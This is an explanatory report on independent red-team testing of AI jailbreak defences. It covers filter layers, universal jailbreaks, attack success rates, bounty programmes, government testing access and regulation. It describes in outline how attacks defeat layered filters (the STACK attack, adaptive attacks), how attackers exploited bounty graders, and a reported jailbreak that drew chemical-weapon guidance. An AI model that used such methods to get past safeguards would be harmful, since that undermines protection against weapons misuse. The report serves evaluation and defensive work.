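# Independent red-team testing of an AI developer's jailbreak defences

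## What an outside test of a jailbreak defence is

Companies that build large AI models add safeguards to the strongest ones to stop users from getting help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to give that help anyway. Developers search for jailbreaks themselves, but in an outside test, people who do not work for the developer search for them. These people act as a red team, a term from military exercises and computer security for a group that plays the attacker to show the defender its weak points.

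Four testers come up often in this field. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body whose red team has worked with most of the leading developers, as its member Xander Davies said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models and their safeguards in areas that bear on national security. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, California, attacks commercial models and publishes a ranking of their defences. Gray Swan is a company that develops automated red-teaming tools and evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its current flagship model, includes tests run with Gray Swan.

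### The layers of a defence

Suppose a developer has forbidden its model to give out the recipe for a certain lemon cake, and a user asks for it. An input filter, usually a smaller AI model trained to recognise forbidden topics, blocks the message if it looks like a request for the recipe. If the message gets through, the next defence is refusal training, in which the developer has trained the main model to decline such requests. If the model answers anyway, an output filter checks the text on its way to the user and cuts it off when a recipe appears. Account-level monitoring looks across many conversations, so a user with forty blocked cake requests may lose the account even though no single message would have justified a ban.

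A lasting jailbreak has to get past the input filter, the main model, the output filter and monitoring. A request disguised well enough to fool the input filter may be too obscure for the main model to interpret. If the model does produce the harmful instructions, they still have to pass the output filter. Monitoring can catch attackers while they are still looking for a disguise that works, because the search takes many failed attempts and those attempts are recorded.

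Real defences follow this pattern with variations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 as "defense in depth". They combine refusal training, classifiers (the filters of the cake example) and later analysis of usage for signs of misuse. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has refusal training, system-level classifiers and offline detection, and refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Some measures control who can reach the model. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it vets some users by hand and then gives them access without certain classifiers. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards prevent a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards prevent that person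 from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new attacks appear.

The number of layers is a poor guide to their strength. FAR.AI's overview of its research, *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*, reports an attack named STACK that defeated a series of filters one layer at a time. It succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios where conventional attacks had succeeded in none. A layer can also fail because content bypasses it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), an account of several months of joint work on safeguards against biological misuse, describes configuration faults found by AISI that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the filters alone would have missed those faults.

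A reader of any test report needs to know which layers of defence were switched on. The jailbreak section of the GPT-6 Astra system card covers attacks on the main model without the production safeguards, and OpenAI states there that the results measure only one layer. In the 2025 work with AISI, OpenAI switched off its account bans so that the testers could keep going. Towards the end, the testers developed a universal attack on the full moderation system. This took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI concludes that monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker. That is a reasonable inference, but nobody tested it because the bans were off.

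### Jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and success rates

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only the probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak uses one method to unlock a whole class of them.

Universal jailbreaks matter most because serious misuse usually takes more than one question. Davies contrasts a model that once says something toxic with a technique that a user can apply repeatedly, over many exchanges, to get accurate, harmful information. In the cake example, the user needs the ingredients, the method and answers to follow-up questions, such as why the sponge has sunk. A universal jailbreak would get all of these, so it is more serious than one that reveals only the oven temperature.

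The share of a domain that a method must unlock to count as "universal" is a matter of convention. FAR.AI's announcement of its ranking, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic refers to a wide range of harmful behaviours but gives no figure. Two reports of no universal jailbreak can therefore mean different things, so each study has to state its threshold.

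FAR.AI's bar is a threshold on the attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the test's stated rule for success:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If a tester applies one disguise to 100 forbidden requests and 80 of the answers meet the rule, the rate is 80%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking. It counts a jailbreak as universal when this rate exceeds 75% in at least one of the domains tested, so this disguise would qualify.

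The same attack success rate can describe quite different situations, depending on what went into the denominator. An average over many attack methods may be low even though one of them works nearly every time. The chance of a successful attack also grows with repetition. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 100, that is about 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why a 1% success rate may offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. For its tests with attackers that adjust over several turns, OpenAI reports results by the number of attempts the attacker is allowed, and the defence succeeds only if the model avoids unsafe help in all of them.

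Jailbreaks also differ from prompt injections, which the same teams often test. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in an indirect prompt injection someone else plants instructions in a web page or document, and an AI agent working for an innocent user follows them. The external Gray Swan tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card covered indirect prompt injection, so a good score on them is weak evidence of whether the model would give harmful instructions to a determined user.

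### Safeguard tests and capability tests

A safeguard test checks whether someone can defeat a model's protections, while a capability test measures what the model could do without them. The two are easy to confuse because the same organisations run both, sometimes on the same model in the same month.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. A test of the model's capabilities should give much the same result for both forms, but an attack on the safeguards could have very different results.

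Testers remove safeguards to measure a model's capability. OpenAI says that AISI ran one set of cybersecurity evaluations of OpenAI's models with the cyber classifiers disabled for this purpose. If a model completes an attack on a simulated network in that configuration, the result is not a jailbreak. *Path to Astra* reports both a capability result and a safeguard result. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits, though OpenAI notes that its Astra capability results reflect a special access tier for defenders, not the ordinary product. In the safeguard test, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Either number alone would be misleading, because the first measures abilities that most users should never reach and the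 second doesn't measure how much damage a successful jailbreak would do.

An incident from June 2026 shows what can happen when a safeguard failure is reported without an assessment of what it enables an attacker to do. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, leading it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. After the US government learned of the report, it placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. In the following weeks, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the jailbreak worked but gave an attacker only what was already available elsewhere. Anthropic had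 a strong interest in that conclusion and ran the comparison itself, though it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a more orderly way to join the two kinds of result. The red team estimates how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards, testing components separately where testing everything at once is impractical and then combining the results. That estimate goes into what AISI calls an uplift model, which calculates how far the added effort would deter misuse. The model also needs dangerous-capability evaluations, which assess what a successful attacker would gain, and threat modelling, which considers who would try and with what resources. Without those inputs, a finding that a jailbreak takes a skilled person three weeks cannot be turned into a level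 of risk, because three weeks may be ample protection for something of little use to criminals but far too little for something that could kill thousands.

A developer can sometimes argue that a risk is low without relying on safeguards. If capability tests show that a model could not do serious harm even with no protection, the strength of the protection hardly matters for that risk. AISI lists this as an alternative argument. The argument becomes harder to use as models improve, and OpenAI cannot use it for Astra in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates the model at the Critical level, at which its rules require stronger safeguards during development and before release.

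### What makes a test third-party

In an outside test of a jailbreak defence, a third-party tester chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions. If a contractor runs the developer's list of prompts, the test is still the developer's own, even though the contractor is outside the company. How independent a test is depends on who picks the methods, who grades the answers, who pays, and who may publish.

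FAR.AI's leaderboard is close to fully independent on most criteria. Timm and colleagues assembled the attacks, set the rule for success and published the results, including unflattering ones. They also shared the unredacted transcripts privately with the affected companies.

The roles were more mixed in AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI. AISI's team devised the attacks, both by hand and with automated methods, and looked for universal jailbreaks. But OpenAI kept a good part of the grading. Its policies defined what counted as biological misuse, and when AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, OpenAI sorted them and decided how to respond. Anthropic divided the work similarly in a scheme it opened in 2026 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and Anthropic reviews them. Anthropic has also drafted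 the severity scale on which it proposes to rate such findings.

There are good reasons for the developer to grade the findings, since it knows its own policy, can reproduce the attack on the live system and has to make the repair. But it also has a reason to rate a finding as minor, and an outsider who sees only the rating cannot tell whether the developer underrated it. The tester should therefore at least keep its own record of what it considers a success.

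Money is harder to trace, because public accounts of tests often leave it out. Government institutes use public funds, but the developer may also contribute. Anthropic, for example, has promised a significant allocation of computing power for US government testing and research. Such help does not make a test worthless, nor does technical help, and some tests could hardly happen without them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government red-teamers direct access to classifier scores, which let them refine their attacks. A tester can accept both kinds of help and remain independent, as long as the developer does not steer the choice of attacks or the verdict.

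What outsiders learn about a test depends on who has the right to publish the results. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The post gives no attack success rate, number of attempts or list of methods from those tests. CAISI may well have good grounds for the judgement, but readers who have only the developer's announcement have little evidence for assessing it.

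### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms build the most advanced models, has its own division of what outsiders can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published in August of that year, names three functions:

- Confirmation: the outsider checks how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions.
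- Robustness: the outsider examines the same safety claims with methods that the developer did not use.
- Supplementation: the outsider lends the developer's team expertise or working hours that it lacks, for instance a biosecurity specialist who helps to design a test.

Red-teaming a jailbreak defence belongs under robustness, where the Frontier Model Forum lists it as adversarial testing. In the cake example, suppose the developer has written 500 disguised requests for the recipe and reports that its defence stops 95% of them. An assessor doing confirmation runs the 500 again, checks the scoring and perhaps finds that the true figure is 91%. This is useful because, according to the Forum, such replication often reveals errors in the original test or an unexpected sensitivity to small changes of wording. But if all 500 requests are single messages, rerunning them won't show what happens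 when a user works towards the recipe over a long conversation. A robustness assessor starts from what an attacker might try, and so might test long conversations too.

The result of robustness work depends heavily on the testers' skill. The work also does not check the developer's figure, so a published 95% could be wrong even if the outside team found no way past the defence.

The Forum's categories include work that is not third-party testing in the stricter sense above. According to its report, sufficiently independent teams inside the company can do some robustness work, and supplementation typically produces a test for the developer's internal use. The report describes the practice of the companies under examination and does not claim to set a standard. As a rule of thumb, it suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous capability threshold, while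 a model near or beyond one might also benefit from robustness testing.

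## Why new defences are seldom tested by outsiders

The main reason to want an outside test is that defences against hostile inputs have a poor record once people other than their inventors attack them. The record begins with image classifiers, AI systems that label pictures. Changes that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and researchers have proposed many defences against this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. They broke six completely and one partially, under the conditions in which the inventors had claimed each defence was secure.

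By 2020 inventors were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence, whereas in 2017 they had done so for almost none. This extra testing didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all the inventors had run adaptive tests. Inventors often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors, all but one team agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

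The same has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They got past all twelve, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the inventors had reported rates near zero. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so these companies know this record well.

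The three teams examined 34 defences and broke 32 at least in part. This doesn't tell us how likely a commercial safeguard is to fail, because the teams chose which defences to examine, and Nasr and colleagues attacked each one in isolation, with ample computing power, without trying to measure how hard the job was. A commercial product has several layers of defence, and the company can ban an attacker partway through. But the results do show that an inventor's own report of a near-zero attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender must show that none can. Inventors test the attacks they have thought of, which are usually the ones they have already blocked.

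### What keeps outsiders away

An outsider can attack an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. AISI also does not seek to impose requirements on developers, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

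The American arrangements are voluntary too. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, May 2026) reported government testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order in June promised a "voluntary process" through which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a broader release. Later that month, OpenAI executives said no such framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. In August, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reported that the review would apply only to models whose developers keep tight control of them, and that it was still unclear how the review would be enforced. Some nonprofits also get early access. FAR.AI, for example, tests unreleased models for many developers.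 A university group without such contacts has to wait for the release, when criminals can also exploit any weakness it finds.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that probing a public model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. Companies that protect researchers who look for ordinary software faults may not protect those who look for jailbreaks, because they often exclude jailbreaks from their security channels, as Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) do. A tester therefore risks a ban, which would end the test. The threat of legal action can also deter researchers, even if no company ever sues. Gleave heads FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, so both have a stake in easier rules, but the usage policies they describe are public.

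A test of safeguards against weapons also produces text that few people should handle. To score a chemical-weapons jailbreak, a specialist must read the answer and judge whether the instructions would work, and the transcript must be kept somewhere safe. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a massively destructive chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He could hardly publish the method to get the company's attention, because others could have used it before any fix.

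Few people can do this work. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of those able to red-team at scale work for the AI companies, and that few organisations have tried to run large outside programmes despite broad support for the idea. An American exercise in 2024, open to any adult resident, enrolled 457 people, but their task was to make a meal planner give harmful advice or a film guide reveal spoilers. Getting past a model's safeguards on weapons takes rarer skills.

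Money is short for similar reasons. Nasr and colleagues drew more than 500 people to an online contest, and human attackers succeeded in every scenario, but the researchers say that large-scale human testing is expensive and that people differ in ability. Automation saves only part of the cost. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen of their defences, so somebody had to study each one. Governments can pay for some of this work. In October 2026 Britain announced a further £120 million for AISI (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), but the institute still has to recruit with lower salaries than the companies offer.

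Developers may also prefer not to have a failure in writing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company that documents its model's risks creates a record that could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Companies also have a reputational motive, because they like to announce that a model withstood outside red-teaming, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. The evidence that these motives prevent tests is circumstantial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm, from which the company later retreated. That shows OpenAI cared about liability, but not that it ever refused a test because of it. When a developer leaves emails unanswered, the reason could also be that its safety team is overworked.

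Outside testing can also take longer than the time available before a launch. OpenAI's joint work with AISI and CAISI on biological safeguards took several months. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on the 1st and Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd. Testers with enough staff could work on both models at once, but a test of several months does not fit into three weeks, or into the 30 days of the American executive order. A developer can let outsiders start on an earlier version, but if it then changes the filters in the week before launch, they will not have tested the final defence.

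### Safe harbours

Some of these obstacles would disappear if companies promised not to penalise good-faith researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided that the researchers follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the same research from account termination. Testers need both, because they could be safe from lawsuits and still lose the accounts they use for testing.

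The hard part is deciding who acts in good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgement to their own "sole discretion". Longpre and colleagues considered changing this the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Otherwise, a company could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrass it. In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and another group of colleagues asked developers to go further and run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and legally protect the people who report them.

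By August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of leading models with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Each runs a bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but researchers must be admitted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anyone can submit to Anthropic's HackerOne scheme for cyber jailbreaks without signing one, but it pays nothing and covers only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the scheme's greater openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened it after the US government had acted against that model. Researchers who test outside these programmes still have no clear protection.

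### Developers' reasons for caution

A working jailbreak is dangerous if it leaks before the developer can repair the defence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, although they criticise the confidentiality agreements. Each additional outside team given access to a model with relaxed safeguards also increases the risk that someone will steal that access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Mythos 5.1 is such a model and is open only to approved partners.

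Testers also vary in skill. An unskilled tester who finds nothing can do harm, because the developer may cite the result as evidence of a strong defence. Google argues more broadly that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because repairs take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In November 2026, Business Standard also described a practical reason to test in-house, which is that a developer's own staff can find weaknesses during training and correct them before release.

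These are good reasons to vet testers, guard transcripts and delay publication until after the repair, but weak ones for excluding all outsiders, since a developer can pick a few teams it trusts. Insiders can lack skill too. The inventors of the defences that were broken in 2018, 2020 and 2025 had tested their own work and missed weaknesses that others found.

### How rare outside tests are

Nobody has published a full count of outside tests of new defences. The British government said in a parliamentary answer that AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This figure does not separate tests of safeguards from tests of capability. Asked in January 2026 which recent models AISI had received before their release, the government replied that it does not give a running commentary on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial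 Intelligence*, 2026).

Companies' written promises are easier to examine. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Four of the criteria directly concern outside tests of safeguards. The results include G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates.

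| Commitment in the framework | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI and G42, 25% | Anthropic 10%; almost no commitment elsewhere |
| Outsiders vet how the company monitors its protections | OpenAI, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%, Google DeepMind 10%, the rest 0% |
| Outsiders repeat the stress tests of those protections | Anthropic, 50% | OpenAI 25%, the other ten between 0% and 10% |
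| The company will not interfere with outside findings | None | All twelve 0% |

Even the better scores slightly overstate the companies' openness to outside testing. Anthropic earned its 50% for promising to share evaluation materials publicly, which does not commit it to letting anyone attack the defence. OpenAI's 50% is based on audits of its security against model theft, which do not cover safeguards against misuse. Its 25% for repeated stress tests reflects a promise to work with outsiders if it considers this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available". Stelling and colleagues also found that no company commits itself to a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, so outside testers would have no published threshold to test against.

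The review covers what companies had promised in writing by 2025, and companies can do more than they promised. OpenAI let AISI attack its full moderation system that year, though OpenAI's framework did not require this. A company can stop such voluntary testing at any time.

A newer assessment is consistent with this. The Summer 2026 Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has used a panel of outside experts to grade AI developers since 2024, includes a category for risk assessment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in that category, a grade that corresponds to "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input". Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The category covers more than jailbreak defences, so the grades are weak evidence of how often outsiders have attacked those defences.

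### The dispute over AISI's access

In September 2026 AISI's goodwill arrangement came close to breaking down. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, which IT Pro said was the first time it had done so with one of its models. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model and was meant to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models.

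Neither company said publicly whether it would comply. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and neither replied to IT Pro before it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic had said when it launched Mythos 5.1 that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners. The British government played the matter down, saying in a statement carried by Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* that AISI continued to work closely with both companies and the US government.

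The block lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, reports that the White House reversed it after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that the work included testing safeguards. He did not list all the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and he conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is.

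By December AISI had published results for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said the institute had received a version before release. So access had resumed for at least one of the two companies. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the published test measured whether the model could break into a simulated company network, and that AISI ran it with the safeguards disabled, so the result is no evidence about the model's jailbreak defence.

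### Audits and tests in law

Laws and accords now push towards more outside scrutiny, but much of it is procedural auditing. In the cake example, a procedural auditor checks whether the company ran the 500 disguised requests it had promised and filed the results, whereas a safeguard tester tries to get the recipe. Some companies already accept procedural audits. Anthropic's framework, as Stelling and colleagues read it, provides for a roughly annual outside review limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and G42 commits to annual external audits of whether it follows its own framework.

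California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law can hold a company to a promise of outside safeguard tests, but few frameworks contain one. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but an auditor can check compliance without testing the safeguards, so the law will lead to such tests only if the auditor's task includes them.

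President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These provisions supervise a company's procedures and do not include outside attacks on its safeguards.

The European Union comes closer to requiring a test. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must carry out adversarial testing, but they may do it themselves. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Code also asks them to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched and found nobody qualified. These evaluators assess the model's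 systemic risk, so they may examine its dangerous capabilities without ever attempting a jailbreak.

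## Choosing who tests and in what form

A developer that wants outsiders to attack its safeguards can invite a government institute, hire a specialist team, offer the public a bounty for each jailbreak they find, or hold an open competition. It can also arrange an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside its offices. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can also attack it uninvited.

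| Form | Who picks the attacks | Who grades | What access testers get | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The institute | The institute, often with the developer | Sometimes unreleased models, filter scores and accounts exempt from bans | Public money and the developer's staff time |
| Hired specialists | The team, within an agreed scope | The team, though the developer may review its report | Often unreleased models, some with fewer safeguards | Fees or free use of the model |
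| Bounty | The participants | The developer, on questions it has set | The defended model, live or in a test version | Prizes, screening and grading |
| Open competition | The participants | The organiser, usually with an automated grader | A chat interface built for the contest | Prizes, computing and appeals |
| Uninvited test | The tester | The tester, then the developer if it responds | Whatever a customer gets | The tester's time and fees, and the risk of a ban |
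| Embedded assessment | The assessor | The assessor | Internal systems, staff and documents | Weeks of work on both sides |

### Government institutes and hired specialists

A small expert team can study one defence for weeks and change its approach as it learns how the layers fit together. That makes it good at finding difficult attacks, such as the universal jailbreak that AISI's testers developed against OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. But it has only a few people's ideas to draw on, so it may overlook an attack that none of them has seen before.

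An institute can also test only what it receives, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. About two months earlier, when the export controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic had promised "designated government partners" earlier access to future models that materially advance capabilities (Quartz, 2026).

A developer largely sets the terms for the teams it hires. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result, but OpenAI reviews and approves what the assessors publish. For GPT-5, teams working on cybersecurity and biology received versions of the model with and without safety measures.

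Most of the work in that post is about what the models can do, and OpenAI distinguishes this work from red teaming safeguards. A reader should check which of the two a contract covered.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

The best-documented bounty tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. The classifiers were trained on examples that AI models wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The constitution permits recipes for mustard, for instance, but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

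*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the defence worked and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

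Participants could use any technique. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on a checklist of harmful details as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

Over two months the testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000 in total. No report answered all ten questions, though nine reports answered more than six. Under a stricter rule, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five.

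This was a good result for the defence, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could hardly have sold it. The successful reports were also weaker than they looked. Many participants had raised their scores by getting very long answers or by making the question less harmful, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the attackers had mostly exploited the grading. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software fault that let up to 128 tokens (word fragments) through after the output filter had flagged the text.

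Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to answer all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports the results.

The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the test. All of them had passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who failed it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. It judged another borderline because the attacker had to feed in parts of an answer. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

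Two features of the demonstration made it easier than a real attack. Participants quickly learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though on a live product it could have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses. The grader made mistakes, but Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26% of its verdicts.

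The bounty and the demonstration took similar numbers of hours but ended differently. Their questions, feedback and prizes also differed, so the comparison is imperfect. The demonstration's length still mattered, because Anthropic would have reported a clean result if the demonstration had closed after five days.

### The 2026 results

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounty rounds on four versions of the defence. It classes an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

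| Version of the defence | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4, at half detail |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, at half detail |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious chats to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | None at half detail |

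The last column uses a different threshold for the third version, so "none" is a weaker claim there than for the production version. This final version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four.

The numbers are too small to show that it beats the third version. At the third version's discovery rate, 198,000 queries would turn up about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If each query had the same independent chance of success, attackers would find one or none nearly half the time.

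Anthropic also changed the incentives between rounds. The first bounty paid out once an answer reached half of the full detail, so participants had little reason to go further. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for answers with at least 75% of the full detail, and shifted money towards universal attacks. It gave participants practice questions with their grading checklists, which improved the submissions, and replaced four of the eight target questions. These changes were sensible, but they make the versions harder to compare.

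The bounty has since become permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that answers a set of harmful biological questions. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model and its live filters, and Anthropic sets the questions and grades the answers at its own discretion. A bounty can also test filters before they are publicly deployed, as did the one announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

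### Why hours are not interchangeable

Bounty reports often lead with total hours, but a thousand hours of testing by a crowd are worth less than a thousand by specialists. Active participants in the first bounty spent about 26 hours each on average, and participants in the public demonstration about 11. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to find. A hundred people who each stop after 11 hours will spend 1,100 hours without completing an attack that takes one person 30 hours to develop.

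Testers in a large crowd also duplicate each other's work, because beginners tend to start with well-known tricks. Repeating these tricks reveals little new. Specialists can recognise a blocked approach sooner and build tools to search for variations.

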